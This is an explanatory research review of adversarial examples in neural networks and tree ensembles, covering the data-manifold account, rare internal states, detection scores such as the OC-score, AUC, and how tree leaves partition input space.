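# Adversarial examples and rarely used internal states in neural networks and tree ensembles

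## Adversarial examples, the data manifold and a model's internal states

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed by a small amount so that a machine-learning model that was right about the original is wrong about the changed version. In 2013, groups around Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio independently showed that even the best neural networks of the day had this weakness, according to *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021). Tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees and are popular for tabular data, have the same weakness.

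Researchers still disagree about why such a small change has such a large effect. A neural network or tree ensemble computes many intermediate results before its output, and the training data produce only some of the possible combinations of these results. One hypothesis is that adversarial examples succeed because they produce combinations that the training data rarely or never did, even when the input looks ordinary.

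### Definition and two cases

Devos, Meert and Davis (2022), in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, use a definition with three conditions. Write T(x) for the label that the model predicts for an input x. A changed input x̃ is an adversarial example of x when:

1. ‖x̃ − x‖ is small according to some norm;
2. T(x) is the correct label for x;
3. T(x̃) ≠ T(x).

The perturbation is the difference x̃ − x, and the norm measures its size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ0 "norm" is the number of features that changed. Condition 3 requires only a different prediction. That prediction is an error if the true label stayed the same, and the reason to think it did is that the perturbation is small. *PermuteAttack* (Hashemi and Fathi, 2020) calls this the proximity assumption.

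For images the assumption is usually safe. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added a faint pattern, computed for each image, to photographs that the image classifier AlexNet had labelled correctly. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps from black to white. The size of the change alone does not explain the errors. When the group added enough random noise to handwritten digits to make them hardly legible, a network still classified about half of them correctly, but it classified none of the adversarial digits correctly.

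Hashemi and Fathi trained a random forest (a tree ensemble that averages its trees' predictions) with ten trees on the German Credit data, a set of 1,000 loan records with 20 fields each. For one customer, aged 22 and borrowing 1,858 marks over twelve months, the predicted probability of default was 0.63. Changing one field, savings, from under 100 marks to over 100 marks lowered the probability to 0.46 and so reversed the prediction. Their search for such changes reversed the prediction for all 400 customers in the test set, changing 2.35 fields on average.

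This loan record fits the definition less neatly than the ostrich examples do. Hashemi and Fathi present it as a counterfactual explanation, which advises the customer on what would have earned a loan. They call the customer "defaulting" without saying whether this was the recorded outcome or the forest's prediction, so it is unclear whether condition 2 holds. The proximity assumption is also doubtful. A customer who really saves more may be a better risk, and the new prediction may then be right. If the customer only writes a higher figure on the form, the risk hasn't changed, so the forest misclassifies the false record if it classified the honest one correctly.

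A small change is also harder to define for a table than for an image. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) uses the example of a bank customer who lies on a loan application, and proposes that the lie should change unimportant fields, such as the number of pets, and avoid those an expert would check, such as salary. *TabAttackBench* (2025) measures how many features change, how far the whole row moves, how far each altered feature moves from its old value, and whether the change disturbs sensitive features. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) replaces similarity as the main constraint with the cost of the change to the attacker.

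Even a stated bound on an attacker's changes can mislead. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, attacked credit models built on Lending Club loans and let the attacker alter only fields that an applicant controls. They scaled every continuous feature to run from 0 to 1 and allowed gradient-based attacks a change of 0.1. Raw incomes in that data run from zero to $8,706,582, so a tenth of the range is about $870,000, nearly ten times the 75th-percentile income. Niewzwaag and colleagues filtered out implausible values before scaling, so the real allowance may have been smaller, but the same problem arises for any feature with a long tail.

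High accuracy on ordinary test data does not protect a model against adversarial examples. When presenting *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024), Cascioli, Devos and colleagues gave the example of a loan model with 99% test accuracy. That accuracy does not show whether an imperceptible change could turn one of the model's rejections into an acceptance. In the paper, they observe that successful attacks on tree ensembles tend to alter the same few features.

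### The data manifold

Input space contains every input that the format permits. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and almost every point in that space looks like television static. Handwritten digits fill a very small part of it. Natural inputs lie on or near a small part of input space called the data manifold, and a point away from it is off-manifold. Tabular data has a manifold too. A row for an applicant aged 19 with thirty years in the same job fits the table's format, but it is off-manifold because no real applicant could match it.

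In geometry, a manifold is a space that looks flat at close range, like the surface of a ball. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* uses the word in a similar sense, illustrating it with a two-dimensional sheet of images inside a three-dimensional input space. *SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) uses it more loosely, for the complicated region where the probability distribution of real images is concentrated.

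Lu and colleagues thought that most adversarial examples probably lie on the data manifold, because they still look like photographs. This inference is loose, since a person looking at a picture cannot tell whether thousands of tiny pixel changes have together moved it off a surface as thin as the manifold. Lu and colleagues contrasted adversarial examples with another kind of fooling image, which looks like noise to a person but which a network confidently labels as some object. Such an image lies outside the region of real images, and the network's label for it is unreliable because training included nothing like it.

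### Internal states

An internal state is what the model computes on the way to its output. In a tree ensemble, it consists of the leaves that the input reaches. Each decision tree tests one feature at a time, such as whether income is below 30,000, and the result determines the next test, until the input reaches a leaf. Each leaf holds a number, and the ensemble adds up the numbers from the leaves the input reaches. The ordered list of these leaves, one per tree, is the output configuration.

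Devos, Perini and colleagues, in *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, a later and peer-reviewed version of the work on trees, draw a miniature ensemble with two trees and one feature. One tree splits at 3 and has two leaves. The other splits at 4 and again at 8 and has three. That makes six pairs of leaves on paper, but a value below 3 cannot also be 4 or more, so only four pairs can occur:

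| Value of the feature | Output configuration |
|---|---|
| below 3 | (1, 1) |
| from 3 to just under 4 | (2, 1) |
| from 4 to just under 8 | (2, 2) |
| 8 or more | (2, 3) |

Suppose the training data contained no value between 3 and 4. The configuration (2, 1) would then never occur in training, but the model could still reach it if an input changed from 2.9 to 3.1.

The output configuration fully determines the prediction. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) uses this in a model of German loan applicants. It groups applicants who land in the same leaf of every tree, so editing the leaf values shifts the predictions for the whole group together.

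A neural network's internal state is its activations, the numbers that its units produce. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit is on when this result is positive, and the activation pattern is the list of which units are on and which are off. For example, a toy network might have two inputs, a and b, and two hidden units that compute a − b and a + b − 1. If a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, the results are 0.3 and −0.1, so the activation pattern is (on, off). If b rises to 0.45, the results become 0.15 and 0.05, so both units are on.

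The activation pattern omits the sizes of the activations, so two inputs with the same pattern can still receive different predictions. In a tree ensemble, inputs with the same output configuration always receive the same prediction, so an adversarial example must have a different configuration from its original. Whether the new configuration is also rare depends on the data.

### Rare inputs and rare internal states

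Rarity among inputs and rarity among internal states are separate properties, and an input can have either, both or neither.

| | Ordinary internal state | Rare internal state |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | A loan applicant with a typical income and a typical loan, who reaches leaves that many training applicants reached together | An adversarial example as the hypothesis describes it: a normal-looking photograph that produces a combination of activations which training photographs seldom produced |
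| Rare input | An applicant with an income of 8,706,582 dollars, in a forest whose highest test on income is at 150,000 | A badly compressed photograph that also disturbs the late layers of the network |

The applicant with the enormous income is hypothetical, but based on the real maximum income in the Lending Club data. In a forest with no income test above 150,000, that applicant reaches the same leaves as an otherwise identical one with an income of 160,000, so the leaves don't reflect how unusual the larger income is.

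Experiments by Lu and colleagues offer rough evidence that rarer inputs to a network don't always produce rarer internal states. Their network received a photograph and a depth map, which records the distance to each point, and judged whether the pair showed a real scene. A separate detector examined the on-off codes of units in two late layers and flagged pairs whose codes resembled those of adversarial examples. It flagged 12.7% of natural pairs from real scenes and between 83% and 90% of adversarial pairs. All-zero depth maps are bizarre inputs, but the detector flagged only 26.0% of pairs containing them, compared with 82.2% of pairs that had gone through low-quality JPEG compression.

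These percentages are only a proxy for rarity. The detector learned from adversarial examples, so a flag means that a state looks more like the states they produce than like a natural one. Whether a state counts as rare also depends on the layer and on how the state is summarised. In the earlier of the two layers, the detector flagged 6.5% of the zero-depth pairs, compared with 10.1% of real scenes. In the later layer, it flagged 25.6% of the zero-depth pairs.

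### From pockets of input space to rare internal states

The idea began as a claim about inputs, when Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" in the manifold that are too improbable to turn up in a test set but lie close to virtually every test case. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line even though a random draw practically never hits one.

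*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) turns the comparison into an explicit classifier. The classifier is meant to tell positive numbers from negative ones, and it labels a number positive if it is either a positive irrational or a negative rational. It is right with probability one on randomly drawn numbers, yet every number has misclassified neighbours at arbitrarily small distances. The paper objects that the analogy doesn't explain why a trained network would learn such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues had pointed to the high non-linearity of deep networks as an explanation for adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions.

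Lu and colleagues located the rarity in the network's internal states rather than in its inputs. They hypothesized that adversarial attacks work by producing late-layer activation patterns that natural examples do not produce, and that the network's final layer is unreliable on those patterns. Devos and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for tree ensembles in 2022. A large ensemble has far more possible output configurations than it has training examples, and they proposed that adversarial examples exploit configurations very different from those the training data produced.

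### Three claims

People who state the hypothesis often combine several claims. The weakest is the correlation claim, that known attacks produce rarer internal states than natural inputs do. The causal claim adds that the model errs because the internal state is rare. The necessity claim is that every adversarial example produces a rare internal state. The 2022 paper on trees combines the correlation and causal claims in one sentence, proposing that adversarial examples produce highly unusual configurations by "exploiting the fact" that training never covered most of them.

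Researchers can establish the correlation claim by running a set of attacks on a set of models, scoring how rare each internal state is against a reference set (the stored internal states of training inputs, usually the correctly classified ones), and comparing the scores with those of natural inputs. A positive result holds for the attacks and models tested, and an attack designed differently could overturn it.

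Such a comparison is not enough to show that rare states cause adversarial examples, because the rarity may be a by-product. An attacker who pushes an input across a decision boundary has to change some of the leaves it reaches or some of its activations, and this may produce an unusual combination that isn't what misleads the model. Varying the rarity of the state while holding the perturbation size and the model's confidence fixed would give better evidence. One could also alter the model. Lu and colleagues speculated that units or activation patterns that the training data never use could be pruned, which should reduce the number of adversarial examples if unused states cause them.

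If the causal claim is right, rare states should also accompany errors when nobody is attacking the network. The figures from Lu and colleagues are mixed. The detector flagged 19.6% of the natural fakes that the network mistook for real scenes, hardly more than the 18.8% it flagged among all natural fakes. But it flagged roughly 93% of the real scenes that the network mistook for fakes (calculated from their table), compared with 12.7% of all real scenes.

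A single adversarial example with an ordinary internal state refutes the necessity claim, at least for that model and measure of rarity. Supporting the claim requires a proof, or a thorough but unsuccessful search for such an example by an attacker who knows about the detector and takes it into account. A detector is secure only if the claim is true or nearly true, since attackers can look for exceptions. Lu and colleagues found possible exceptions in 2017. DeepFool, an attack that changes an image just enough to cross the nearest decision boundary, evaded their detector more easily when the network had to choose among many classes. They thought this was probably because local classification errors become easier to exploit "without producing strange ReLU activations".

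In the peer-reviewed paper on trees, Devos and colleagues assume that adversarial examples have unusual output configurations, and prove that such configurations lie on average further from the reference set than ordinary ones. This theorem justifies the score they use to measure rarity. It does not prove that adversarial examples must be unusual, because it assumes that they are.

### Scores, thresholds and AUC

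A detector based on the hypothesis scores each new input by how rare its internal state is. For tree ensembles, Devos and colleagues use the OC-score, which is the number of leaves that differ between the input's output configuration and the closest configuration in the reference set with the same predicted class. An operator sets a threshold, and the model makes no prediction for any input that scores above it. A lower threshold stops more adversarial examples but also rejects more normal inputs.

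AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises how well a score separates adversarial examples from natural inputs across all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example scores higher than a randomly chosen natural input, with ties counting half. Suppose four natural inputs score 0, 1, 1 and 4, and two adversarial examples score 3 and 5. The adversarial example scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. Flagging all scores above 2 catches both adversarial examples but also flags one of the four natural inputs. Flagging only scores above 4 avoids flagging any natural inputs but misses one of the adversarial examples.

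An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and random scores would give 0.5. Values below 0.5 occur when the score ranks inputs in the wrong order. Devos and colleagues found this in 2022 with a rival score, ambiguity, which is high when the model's confidence in its prediction is low. On the phoneme dataset, natural inputs had a mean ambiguity of 0.017. The closest possible adversarial examples lay just across the decision boundary and had a mean of 0.68, so they were easy to detect by their ambiguity. When the attacker could make perturbations five times the median size of those closest ones, the adversarial examples' mean ambiguity fell to 0.008. The model's confidence was then higher for its mistakes than for its correct predictions, so ranking by ambiguity made the natural inputs look more suspicious.

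AUC does not account for how common attacks are. The 2022 experiments mixed 500 adversarial examples with 2,500 natural inputs on most datasets, and the peer-reviewed version used equal numbers of each. A deployed model may face far fewer attacks. If one input in a thousand is adversarial, and the chosen threshold flags 90% of adversarial examples and 5% of natural inputs, then out of 100,000 inputs the detector flags 90 of the 100 adversarial examples and 4,995 natural inputs. Fewer than 2% of the flagged inputs are adversarial. Devos and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable threshold may be difficult to set in practice, and that how good a detector has to be depends on its use.

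## How far the data manifold explains adversarial examples

The best-known geometric explanation of adversarial examples is that a small perturbation moves an input off the data manifold, into a region the training data did not cover. This explanation concerns inputs rather than internal states, and it fits much of what attacks on image classifiers do. However, researchers have found adversarial examples on the manifold, and random noise moves images off it while causing few errors.

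### The off-manifold account

Training adjusts a classifier until it labels the training inputs correctly. Those inputs lie on or near the data manifold, so training constrains the classifier's output there much more than elsewhere. In directions away from the data, the output can change steeply without lowering training accuracy. If it does, the decision boundary (the surface where the predicted label changes) passes close to the data, and a small step can cross it.

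Suppose that inputs have two features, x₁ and x₂, that x₂ is zero for every training input, and that the correct label is the sign of x₁. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ + Kx₂ is perfectly accurate on the training inputs for any K, because Kx₂ is always zero. The distance from the point (1, 0) to the decision boundary is 1/√(1 + K²), which is 1 when K = 0 but about 0.01 when K = 100. When K = 100, the shortest path to the boundary runs almost exactly along x₂, the direction in which the training data never vary.

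The example shows that the training data permit a large K, but not why training would produce one. Researchers have offered several reasons.

### Why the boundary comes close to the data

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, blamed overfitting. They showed that a flat boundary can tilt along a direction in which the data vary little without changing many predictions. For normally distributed data, tilting the boundary from angle θ₁ to θ₂ changes this fraction of the predictions:

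(1/π) · [arctan(r · tan θ₂) − arctan(r · tan θ₁)]

The ratio r is the standard deviation of the data along the tilting direction divided by the standard deviation along the direction the classifier mainly used before. With r = 0.001, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the predictions. The same tilt reduces the distance between the boundary and the average image of each class by a factor of about six (calculated from their formulas).

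Tanay and Griffin then trained linear support vector machines, which fit a flat boundary with a wide margin, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. They varied the regularisation, a penalty that discourages overfitting. Under the strongest regularisation, the classifier's weight vector was about 4 degrees from the line joining the two class averages. Under the weakest, the angle was about 83 degrees, the adversarial perturbations looked like faint noise, and test error was higher than at an intermediate setting. Tanay and Griffin hypothesised that a non-linear version of this tilting affects deep networks, but they tested only linear classifiers.

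One of their results complicates the simplest form of the account. The boundary never tilted along directions in which the training images did not vary, although training did not constrain it in those directions. Overfitting needs some variation along a direction, because the classifier uses that variation to separate difficult training examples.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, emphasised the codimension, d − k, where k is the dimension of the manifold and d is the dimension of the input space. A classifier that withstands every perturbation of size ε must be right throughout a d-dimensional tube of radius ε around the manifold. Adversarial training, which trains the model on perturbed copies of its training inputs, directly covers only the balls of radius ε around those inputs. For a fixed training set, the fraction of the tube inside those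 balls shrinks at least as fast as (2π/(d − k))^(k/2) as the codimension grows.

To test the effect of codimension, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks to separate two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3. They sampled 1,000 training points on each circle, then added more and more dimensions in which every data point had the value zero. The networks became steadily easier to attack as the codimension rose, even though they had plenty of data on the circles. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, correctly classified essentially all the same adversarial examples. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also proved that such a classifier resists perturbations up to a certain size if the training points cover the manifold densely enough. Unused dimensions therefore give an attacker more ways to perturb an input, but whether the attack succeeds depends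 on the classifier.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, by Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, proposes that training itself pulls the decision boundary toward the data manifold. During an early "clinging" phase, the boundary moves very close to the whole manifold. During a slower "dimpling" phase, it bends slightly to one side or the other of the training examples. If the network's output changes steeply off the manifold, these dimples can be shallow, which makes the network easier to train. Almost every image then lies just above or below the boundary.

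They observed both phases in small networks trained on a line in a plane and on a plane in three-dimensional space. With a ResNet50 network and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they could measure only the average distance from test images to the boundary. This distance fell during the first few passes through the training data, then fluctuated without falling further. The pattern fits the model, but average distances don't show whether the boundary has dimples.

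### Which directions attacks take

All these versions predict that adversarial perturbations point mostly off the manifold. In their circle experiment, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell produced perturbations with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step in the direction that increases the network's error, and measured their angles to the circle. Most were nearly perpendicular to it, but so are most random directions in a high-dimensional space. The last column of the table gives the figures for random directions, calculated from the geometry.

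| Codimension | FGSM perturbations within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° of perpendicular |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

The attack perturbs inputs in directions off the manifold clearly more often than chance when the codimension is low, but slightly less often than chance when it is 500, which is closer to the codimension of real images.

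Shamir and colleagues made this comparison for images. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into k numbers and reconstructs it from them. Around each test image, they computed the flat k-dimensional surface along which the reconstruction moves when those numbers change slightly. They then attacked the classifier with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps, and split each perturbation into parts on and off that surface. A random vector in n dimensions is about √(n/k) times as long as its on-manifold part.

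| Images | n | k | Whole perturbation ÷ on-manifold part | Same ratio for a random vector | Share of the attack's effect due to the on-manifold part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 16 | 3.68 | 7 | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 5.59 | 4.89 | 4% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 150,528 | 3,584 | 5.5 | 6.48 | 2% |

CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which perturbations avoided the manifold more than random vectors do. The last column is weaker evidence than it looks that the networks rely on off-manifold directions, because a locally linear classifier whose output changed fastest in a random direction would give a share of k/n, or about 2%, 4% and 2%.

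Shamir and colleagues also restricted attacks to either on-manifold or off-manifold directions. On-manifold attacks had to move the input 3.6 to 6.2 times as far as unrestricted ones, while off-manifold attacks had to move it only 1% to 3% further. For a locally linear classifier, both results follow from the ratios in the table, so they add little independent evidence. Together, the measurements show that attacks work mainly through off-manifold directions, which are by far the most numerous. They give little support to the stronger claim that training makes networks especially sensitive in those directions.

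Comparing two networks on the same images is more informative, because the number of dimensions is then the same for both. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) reports that adversarial training with a stronger attack brings adversarial examples closer to their projections on the manifold, and conjectures that such training removes the boundary's tilt. Shamir and colleagues expect a similar change, but because adversarial training deepens the dimples in the boundary, so the shortest route across it runs more along the manifold.

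### Likelihood measurements

*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) measured how probable adversarial images are instead of looking for the data manifold. It used PixelCNN, a generative model that gives each colour value in an image a probability based on the values before it. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole image. Song and colleagues trained PixelCNN on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, without any information about the classifier or the attacks.

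For each new image, they counted the training images that were no more likely than it. If T of N training images meet this condition, the image's p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1). New images from the same distribution as the training images should have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the p-values of unaltered test images were spread nearly evenly. They then attacked a ResNet classifier with four methods, changing each colour value by at most 8 of the 255 steps. The adversarial images had lower p-values, most clearly for FGSM and its repeated version, the basic iterative method. The difference was smaller but still visible for DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, both of which look for very small perturbations.

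However, low likelihood alone was not enough to make the classifier fail. The group also added random noise of up to 8 steps to the 10,000 test images and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a higher number means a less likely image. Of the unaltered images, 175 exceeded 4.5 bits, compared with 9,874 of the noisy ones. But the noise reduced the classifier's accuracy only from 92.0% to 87.3%, while each of the four attacks reduced it to 15% or less.

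Song and colleagues replied that nothing in the training data guarantees this resistance to noise. They described a modified classifier that gives a random label to any image above 4.5 bits. By their calculation, it would be 90.6% accurate on unaltered images and 11.0% on noisy ones. Real networks do much better on noise, which they attributed to inductive bias, the way a type of model tends to extend what it has learned to new inputs. The off-manifold account therefore does not by itself explain why networks go wrong in some unfamiliar directions and not in others.

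Their defence, PixelDefend, comes closer to testing cause and effect. It changes each colour value by up to 16 steps to make the image more likely, then passes the result to the unmodified classifier. Against the strongest of the attacks, this raised the ResNet's accuracy from 0% to 46%. The higher likelihood may explain the improvement, but the changes can be up to twice as large as the attack's, so they could also have erased the adversarial pattern. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced accuracy to 9% with an attack designed for this defence.

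### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, avoided having to approximate a manifold by inventing a dataset. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which sphere the point is on. The two spheres are the data manifold, so moving a point along its original sphere keeps it on the manifold and doesn't change its correct label. According to *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues could find points on the spheres that networks confidently misclassified once the space had more than 60 dimensions. This happened even when a network made no errors on a huge validation set.

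Gilmer and colleagues proved that a classifier's error rate limits how far, on average, a point can be from the nearest error, whatever the model. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) explains that this follows from geometry, because among all regions of a given size on a sphere, a round cap has the fewest points within any given distance of it. In high dimensions, even a tiny cap is close to most of the sphere. If errors cover a thousandth of the radius-1 sphere in 500 dimensions, the average distance to the nearest one is at most about 0.14. If they cover a millionth, the limit rises to about 0.21 (both calculated with a normal approximation). Two random points on that sphere are typically about 1.41 apart. The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained came close to the limit, so on this dataset a very low error rate is enough to produce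 adversarial examples.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes how such errors arise in a classifier that ignores some coordinates. Suppose a classifier uses only 400 of 500 coordinates and labels a point "outer" if the used part is longer than 1.03. The used part is about 1.16 long for a typical outer point and 0.89 for a typical inner one, so errors on random points are extremely rare. An attacker can shrink the used part of an outer point to just under 1.03, then stretch the ignored part until the total length is 1.3 again. The new point is still on the outer sphere and only about 0.25 from the original, but the classifier labels it "inner".

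These errors come from what the model learned, since the spheres are easy to separate. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a feature of the data that supports a nearly perfect classifier even under attack. Nearest-neighbour classification, which worked very well on the circles, fails on the spheres because a point on the outer sphere is typically about 1.84 from other outer points but only 1.64 from inner ones, so its nearest neighbour usually has the wrong label.

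Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argued that the spheres experiment tests a different situation from theirs. A sphere in 500 dimensions is 499-dimensional, so its codimension is only 1, and the training points covered it very sparsely. In their own experiment, the training points covered the circles well and the networks classified the manifold perfectly, but adversarial examples still existed. The spheres experiment thus isolates the effect of gaps in what the model has learned about the manifold, while the circles experiment isolates the effect of training data not constraining the model away from it.

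Adversarial examples for photographs probably occur both on and off the data manifold. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), Stutz, Hein and Schiele confirmed that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold. They also found adversarial examples on it, even when they had to approximate the manifold with a VAE-GAN, a type of generative model. Models that better resisted the on-manifold examples also generalised better to new data, and training on such examples improved generalisation. This suggests that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary test errors that an attacker finds by searching.

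The on-manifold attacks by Shamir and colleagues support the same conclusion. On ImageNet, the average perturbation had an ℓ2 norm of 0.849. Spread evenly over 150,528 colour values, this is about half a step on the 255-step colour scale, too little for a person to see. On CIFAR-10, the average on-manifold perturbation was equivalent to nearly nine steps per value, and the changes were visible. One attack got a plane classified as a bird partly by shortening its wings. If such a change goes far enough, the picture starts to show the other class, and the new label is no longer clearly an error.

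### Why distance from the manifold is hard to measure

Nobody has an exact description of the manifold of natural images, so every measurement depends on an approximation. In the experiments by Shamir and colleagues, the approximation error was larger than many of the perturbations. CIFAR-10 test images were on average 7.88 away from the autoencoder's reconstructions, while off-manifold adversarial examples were 0.305 away from the originals. The paper's reported mean squared error implies a smaller reconstruction gap, about 0.55, which is still larger than the perturbation. The measured directions may still be roughly right, since the method uses the slope of the surface near the reconstruction. But the researchers could not tell from the autoencoder alone whether a particular adversarial image was on the true manifold.

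Shamir and colleagues also chose the number of dimensions, k, by setting how many numbers the autoencoder could use to represent each image. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they trained it on only two classes. Doubling k would divide the expected ratio for a random vector by √2, and more of any perturbation would tend to count as on-manifold.

Likelihood models don't need a value for k, but they give every possible image some probability. They rank images from more to less typical without marking where the manifold ends, so researchers have to choose a cut-off, such as 4.5 bits. Song and colleagues also noted that PixelCNN detects perturbations that lower an image's likelihood much more easily than those that raise it. An attacker who found a perturbation that raised the likelihood could therefore fool the classifier with an image that PixelCNN doesn't rate as unusual.

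### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines a network's perceptual manifold for a concept as the set of images that the network accepts as examples of that concept, and argues that attacks succeed because this set has far too many dimensions. In CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, images sampled from the manifold for "a photo of a bedroom" look like noise to people. The paper reports that more robust networks have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, and that random images lie further from manifolds with fewer dimensions. Both results fit the idea that training leaves too much of input space unconstrained, though a correlation across networks doesn't show that reducing the dimension would make a network robust.

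In *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for inputs that differ greatly from an original but receive the same label, and found them spread widely through input space. These inputs are further evidence that a network's labels mean little far from the data, though they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense.

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, and this transfer is harder for the account to explain. Song and colleagues thought that low likelihood could explain it, because classifiers trained on the same data all lack examples from the same regions. Shamir and colleagues left transfer as an open problem, but hoped that the shared shape of the image manifold would help to explain it. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) instead attributes failures of transfer to the off-manifold parts of a perturbation,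 which exploit quirks of the network that the attacker used, and proposes suppressing them. If this is right, the errors that networks share lie closer to the data than the off-manifold account suggests. But the method often relies on simple operations, such as resizing the image or reducing its colour depth, which may improve transfer by removing fine detail, whether or not they bring the image closer to the manifold.

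### What the account predicts about internal states

An off-manifold input does not always produce a rare internal state. In the two-feature example with K = 100, training inputs have x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ = 0. Changing (1, 0) to (1, −0.02) moves it off the manifold and reverses the prediction. If the model has a single hidden unit that computes x₁ + 100x₂, the unit's value changes from 1 to −1, which is also its value for the ordinary input (−1, 0). If the model instead has two hidden units, one computing x₁ and the other 100x₂, the second unit's value is −2, although it was 0 for every training input. The two models give the same output for every input, but the adversarial example produces a rare internal state only in the second.

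On-manifold inputs can also produce rare internal states. In the sphere classifier that uses 400 coordinates, those coordinates of the altered outer point have a length just under 1.03, which is very rare for random points on either sphere. To reduce that length to 0.89, which is typical for an inner point, the attacker would have to move the outer point by about 0.45, more than the gap of 0.3 between the spheres. The smaller perturbation, which stops just under 1.03, therefore produces a rarer state than the larger one would.

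The off-manifold account therefore supports the correlation claim only if the model's internal computations keep unfamiliar directions separate from familiar ones. *GeoDetect* (2026) offers evidence that this happens in CLIP, which represents each image as a vector called an embedding. The paper measured how much of each embedding lay along directions in which the embeddings of unaltered images hardly vary, and found that this amount was larger for adversarial images.

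*GeoDetect* gives the attacker's best embedding as λ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z, where z is the original embedding and λ is a positive constant. If Σ is the covariance of the unaltered embeddings, the formula multiplies each component of z by λ/(σ² + λ), where σ² is the variance in that direction. With λ = 1, a component in a direction with variance 9 shrinks to a tenth of its size, while one in a direction with variance 0.01 barely changes. The rarely used directions therefore make up a larger share of the new embedding. This supports the correlation claim for one kind of internal state, but it doesn't show whether the unusual components cause the errors. Embeddings of images with random noise would be a useful comparison, because such images are also off-manifold but networks usually classify them correctly.

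Researchers can use the OC-score to measure directly how rare a tree ensemble's internal state is, and compare the results with those of anomaly detectors that examine only the input.

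## How small changes reach unseen combinations of leaves in tree ensembles

The OC-score treats a tree ensemble's internal state as a list of leaves, one per tree. Because of how decision trees divide input space, a small change to an input can replace many of these leaves at once, and the new list may be one that no training input produced.

### Leaves and boxes

Each test in a decision tree compares one feature with a threshold, so the tests on the way to a leaf confine some features to intervals. If those tests are "income is at least 30,000" and "age is below 40", the leaf receives every applicant under 40 with an income of 30,000 or more, whatever the other features are. This region is the leaf's box. An input that reaches one particular leaf in each of M trees lies in all M boxes, and the overlap of these boxes is itself a box. Devos and colleagues write it as

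box(o) = [u₁, v₁) × [u₂, v₂) × … × [u_d, v_d)

Here o is the output configuration, d is the number of features, and u_k and v_k are the tightest limits that the M leaves place on feature k.

All inputs in the same box reach the same M leaves and so receive the same prediction. The boxes fill the input space without overlapping, so a prediction can change only when an input crosses from one box into another.

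Many attacks on neural networks follow the slope of the output, but a tree ensemble's output has zero slope inside a box of inputs that reach the same leaves. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, therefore search through lists of leaves, which they call leaf tuples, instead of moving the input by small continuous steps. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) uses nearly the same concept, a tuple of paths with its box, and illustrates it with a model of loan eligibility.

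Some lists of leaves are impossible because their boxes have no point in common. A list can be checked by comparing its leaves in pairs, because if every two boxes overlap, all of them share a point. This is true because each box covers an interval along each feature, and intervals on a line that overlap in pairs always have a point in common.

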